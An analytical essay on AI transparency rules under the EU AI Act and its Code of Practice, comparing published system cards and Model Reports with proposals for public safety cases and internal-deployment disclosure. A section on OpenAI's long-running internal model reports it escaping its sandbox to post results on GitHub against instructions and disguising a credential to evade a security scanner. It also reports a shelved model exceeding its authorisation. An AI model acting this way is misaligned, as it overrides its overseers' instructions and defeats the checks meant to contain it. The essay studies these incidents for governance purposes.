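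The plan partly addresses the risk that companies will skip embarrassing tests. If anyone can buy computing time and run experiments on the latest models, a company can't stop others from running a test it skipped. Kokotajlo's 2025 proposal to give 10,000 researchers access would have a similar effect. A rule that only requires companies to publish their own results lacks this safeguard, so it would have to require the tests as well.

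Companies may also publish documents that look thorough but contain little. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and the means of ensuring that their disclosures are accurate. Even American food labels have this problem, and AI is harder to check because it is so complex. METR had a similar experience, even with helpful contacts. They passed their answers to its questions up the management chain, where lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, and METR received what its evaluator calls a "Very Official Response".

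Outsiders need something to compare developers' documents with. The 2026 plan calls direct access to models perhaps the most important form of transparency, and much more informative than evaluation results or general descriptions of behaviour. Employees can also provide a check. Under Kokotajlo's proposal, an engineer who knows that a safety case leaves out a failed test can say so without first asking the communications department.

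Legal protection matters because employees who expect to lose their jobs for speaking up are unlikely to do it, even when they have permission. It makes publishing a false report riskier for the company, though it can't guarantee that a report is true.

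## Where do the published documents fall short of those proposals?

The published documents fall short mostly on timing. The best system cards now contain much of what Ball and Kokotajlo asked for in 2024, but developers release them when customers get the model. The proposals are mainly about the months before that, when only the developer has it.

In a 2025 post, *Only the US can make us ready for AGI, but Europe just made us readier*, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, called the Code "a win for humanity", largely because of what companies would have to document and report to officials. It complained that companies need not publish their Frameworks or Model Reports, and asked them to publish both and justify any redactions. It also warned that European officials would probably not be told about a risky model that a company used only internally.

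The table compares the proposals with the Code and what companies do. "None confirmed" means that no such disclosure is confirmed for at least one signatory, such as Mistral.

| Subject | What the proposals ask for | What the AI Office receives | What Measure 10.2 requires in public | Fullest practice | Thinnest practice | How the fullest practice compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities before release | Notice of a major new capability when the company first observes it; later, the best internal scores | Forecasts of when models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far | Nothing about a particular model | OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber capabilities | None confirmed | Exceeds the Code; broadly meets the 2024 demand in this one case |
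| Internal deployment | A safety case for internal models; access for 10,000 outside researchers | The Framework, which covers models in use; past uses of each released model | At most a summary of the Framework | OpenAI's accounts of internal use and incidents | None confirmed | Exceeds the Code; too late to meet the demand |
| Training goals and specifications | A public specification | The specification, including the system prompt | Nothing specific | Anthropic's constitution and system prompts; OpenAI's Model Spec | None confirmed | Exceeds the Code; largely meets the demand |
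| Full safety argument | A public safety case, with redactions, kept up to date | A detailed justification, its safety margins and the conditions under which it would fail | High-level results and safety measures, if necessary | Anthropic's system cards and Risk Report; OpenAI's system cards | Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with six pages | Exceeds the Code; partly meets the demand |
| Raw evaluation evidence | Direct access to models; in 2026, nearly all experiments | All relevant results, with at least five random samples from each evaluation | Nothing | Scores, methods and some findings by outside evaluators | No card for Grok 4 until 42 days after launch | Exceeds the Code; does not meet the demand |
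| Development plans | In 2025, a promise not to train AGI in secret; in 2026, nearly all research | An outline of the next six months | Nothing specific | Anthropic's roadmaps of safety goals | None confirmed | Exceeds the Code; does not meet the 2026 demand |

At least one company goes beyond the Code on every subject in the table, which is easy because Measure 10.2 requires so little. Companies come closest to the proposals on specifications. Ball and Kokotajlo noted in TIME that Anthropic had published the constitution it used to train its models and the system prompts it gave Claude, and that OpenAI had published its Model Spec. However, a specification only describes intended behaviour, and the public can't assume that a company's internal models follow the published one.

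OpenAI also gave early notice of one dangerous capability. Before it released Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that preliminary evidence suggested the model might meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The 2024 proposal would have let the company stay anonymous, so OpenAI did more than the proposal required in that respect. But it published the warning after the Hugging Face breach, when silence would have been hard to defend. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI's staff first saw the evidence, so they can't judge how prompt the warning was.

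Companies could provide some of the missing raw evidence with little extra work by publishing the harmless samples from the random sets they already select for the AI Office. Readers could then see typical behaviour instead of examples that a company had picked. Companies would still have to withhold samples that contain dangerous biological information or would spoil a test for later models.

The row on development plans makes the companies look worse than they are, because the 2024 and 2025 proposals don't ask for research plans. Only total research transparency would reveal those plans, and it is proposed as part of an agreement between governments.

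### When does internal use count as placing on the market?

The Framework covers more of a model's life than the Model Report does. In Measure 1.1, Samwald and colleagues require signatories to take into account the models they are "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". In the glossary, "use" includes use by the signatory itself. But the Model Report is due only when the company places the model on the market. The AI Office may therefore know a company's general rules for internal models without having a report on the most powerful of them.

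The AI Office may at least know that such a model exists. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the criterion for high-impact capabilities, or after the provider learns that it will. A provider can usually predict this before training ends, because it has to reserve the computing power in advance. The notification doesn't cover what the provider's staff then do with the model.

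Under Recital 97 of the Act, a model can count as placed on the market even if it never leaves the company. This happens when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. The recital makes an exception for a model used in purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties, as long as the use doesn't affect people's rights.

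Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use that fails either condition of that exception counts as placing the model on the market. A company that never sells a model but uses it to screen customers' conversations for signs of misuse would probably have to write a Model Report, because the service may depend on the screening and the screening affects customers' privacy. If the company used the same model only to look for mathematical proofs, it probably wouldn't have to.

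Most of the interesting cases are in between. A coding agent might write a large part of the software behind a chatbot. The company could say the agent isn't essential, because human programmers could have done the work. A regulator could answer that the company no longer has enough programmers to do it. The same argument could arise over a large internal model that produces training data for a smaller model that the company sells. Customers never use the larger model, but the smaller one might not exist in anything like its present form without it.

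Companies can also argue from the Act's definitions. Article 3 defines placing on the market as first making a model available on the Union market, which normally means supplying it to someone. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A recital can help interpret these articles but can't override them, and the Commission's guidelines don't bind the courts. A company whose staff use a model only in California could add that nobody has put the model into service in the Union.

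The company has a strong case if it uses the model purely for research, but a weak one if the model runs part of a European service. The AI Futures Project is roughly right that companies don't have to file reports for models they don't place on the EU market, but its post doesn't mention that the Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market.

The group expects this gap to grow. It predicted in 2025 that serving the most advanced models to the public would become expensive, and that companies would earn more by using their computing power for automated research. Companies would then release fewer models in Europe and produce fewer Model Reports. That hadn't happened by November 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagship models. But the prediction concerns a later stage of development, and some of the strongest versions already go only to selected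 organisations.

### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

A case from 2026 shows how much the timing matters. In about the third week of May, OpenAI announced that an internal model, which could work by itself for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. About two months later, on 20 July, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which described how the same model had misbehaved during limited internal use.

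In one incident, staff had told the model to post the results of a test only to an internal Slack channel, but the test's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox meant to isolate it, found one and posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. In another incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and disguised a login credential to get past a security scanner. It stated openly that it was trying to circumvent the scanner.

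OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. Because each step may look harmless by itself, it also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access "several weeks" before 20 July.

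Measure 10.2 would probably not have required OpenAI to tell the public about the incidents by any particular date. The model's known uses look like research, so OpenAI probably didn't have to write a Model Report, and without a report there is nothing to summarise. But the examples also show the model doing ordinary engineering work on company systems. If some of that work was essential to ChatGPT, OpenAI might have had to write a report, but it doesn't describe the model's tasks in enough detail to tell.

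The company had to keep its Framework up to date, and had published a summary of it on 28 May. If it treated the new monitoring as a material update, its promise to publish a changelog within 30 days would have applied. But the company could have reported better monitoring of long tasks in that changelog without mentioning that a model had escaped from its sandbox.

The AI Office might have received more information than the public. The duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days might have applied, since Commitment 9 covers the entire life of a model. OpenAI could argue that posting test results on GitHub was at worst a near miss, and that a research model is outside the Act. Even if it lost both arguments, the incident report would be confidential.

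Some of the proposals would have helped more than others if OpenAI had followed them. The duty proposed in 2024 to announce major capabilities might not have applied, since it relies on the thresholds in a company's own safety plan. OpenAI's plan has no threshold for mathematics, and nobody outside the company knows whether the model crossed one for cyberattacks. The public safety case would have been more useful because it would have covered internal models. Readers could then have asked, before the incidents, how OpenAI knew that the sandbox would hold against a model that kept trying for an hour.

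The 2025 version of Kokotajlo's proposal, in the AI Futures Project essay, would probably have made the incidents public. It requires a company to keep its safety case up to date, and it's difficult to see how OpenAI could have done so after an escape without mentioning it. Employees could also have written about the incidents without asking permission. Under this version, the public would have heard about them at about the time of the pause. Under total research transparency, outsiders could have requested the records almost immediately.

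The case also shows a weakness in the 2025 proposal. OpenAI found the problems while few people had access and was able to stop. The 10,000 outside researchers Kokotajlo proposes might have found the same behaviour sooner, but their access would also have given a model that escapes from sandboxes many more chances to do so. He asks for heavy monitoring of this access, but OpenAI was monitoring too, and its controls turned out to be poor at judging long sequences of actions. A safer rule would give a small group access first and widen it once the monitoring had worked.

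The public learned about the achievement about two months before it learned about the failures, which OpenAI disclosed only after it had restored access. The article describes candidly what the model did, but it doesn't give the dates of the incidents or the pause, the number of incidents, or the number of employees with access. Readers can therefore tell only that OpenAI knew about the failures for at least several weeks before disclosing them.

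The model's GitHub post was an earlier public trace of the incident. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it, and six later record submissions cited it. One came from a test of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which had found the post and built on it. People could see and use the model's idea, but they probably could not have learned from the post that the model had broken out of a sandbox to share it.

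OpenAI published the article on the day it found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The article doesn't mention the attack, though OpenAI may have finished writing it before finding out. In it, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since access to the long-running model resumed. That may well be true of this model, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a description of OpenAI's internal testing in general.

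### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI seems to have used testing as a safety framework is meant to be used, by holding back a model after a bad result.

That decision also removed the main trigger for a report under the Code. A signatory must submit a Model Report for a model it judges safe enough to sell, but usually not for one it judges unsafe. The reports that reach the AI Office therefore leave out some of the most informative failures, as would any public summaries based on them. If GPT-6.2, released in November, grew out of the shelved model, its Model Report may describe some of what went wrong.

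A public safety case for internal models would have covered GPT-6.1 while staff were using it, even if OpenAI never released it. OpenAI would have had to explain what went wrong in the tests and whether employees could still use the model. Anthropic's proposed transparency rules wouldn't have helped, because they require system cards only for models a company deploys.

### Which gaps could a broad reading close?

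The broad reading of "necessary", which is based on what outsiders need to know, would help most when a model is released. Every clearly more capable model would have a summary of its risks, including manipulation if that was a significant finding. The summary could also give the conditions, already reported to the AI Office, under which the company's argument for release would fail. The company might also have to publish its general rules for using models internally before release, since these belong in the Framework.

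A broad reading of the Code might occasionally make an incident with an internal model public. Under Measure 7.6, a near miss involving a "similar model" can be a reason to update the Model Report of a model already on the market, and Measure 10.2 covers such updates. But Samwald and colleagues define similar models as having materially similar capabilities and propensities. OpenAI could argue that its long-running model was different because it kept trying where earlier models stopped, so even a broad reading probably would not have made the July incident public.

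Other gaps would remain however "necessary" is interpreted, because the measure provides for a summary of an existing document. The Code would have to change to set a deadline, require the full report with redactions instead of a summary, or make companies publish their random samples. A revised Code could also require an interim Model Report when staff first use a model that the company intends to sell. Article 55 of the Act would give some support to such a rule, because it covers systemic risks from the development and use of models as well as from placing them on the market.

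The AI Futures Project supports the Code's grace period of about three weeks for Model Reports on released models, because safety teams under pressure to launch would otherwise write hasty ones. A report due on the first day of internal use could be rushed too. A short notice on that day, with the full argument some weeks later, would avoid most of the problem.

Models that a company never intends to sell are harder to cover. A voluntary code can't extend the Act to research models that the Act's definition excludes, so the legislature would have to change that definition or create a separate duty for internal deployment. It would also have to legislate to bind Meta, give thousands of outside researchers access or fine companies directly for not publishing.

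Employees would need a change in the law too. Article 87 of the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act, so the AI Futures Project's claim that the Act gives employees no new whistleblower protection is too strong. But if the Act doesn't cover a dangerous research model, an employee who reveals it may not be reporting a breach.

Companies could disclose more about their internal use of AI now. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on governing internal deployment, recommends several layers of protection and suggests that openness about internal systems could form part of partnerships with governments. IFP wants companies and industry bodies to publish trends in automated AI research. Neither approach requires a company to reveal its methods, and outsiders could use figures on how much of its research is done by AI systems to decide when to start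 asking about a model they haven't seen.

A stricter European law might still fail when it matters most. The AI Futures Project argues that a company close to AGI may care little about European customers or fines, and could leave the EU. It concludes that only the companies' home governments could still enforce such rules at that point. California already requires companies to report risks from internal use, but the public doesn't see these reports.
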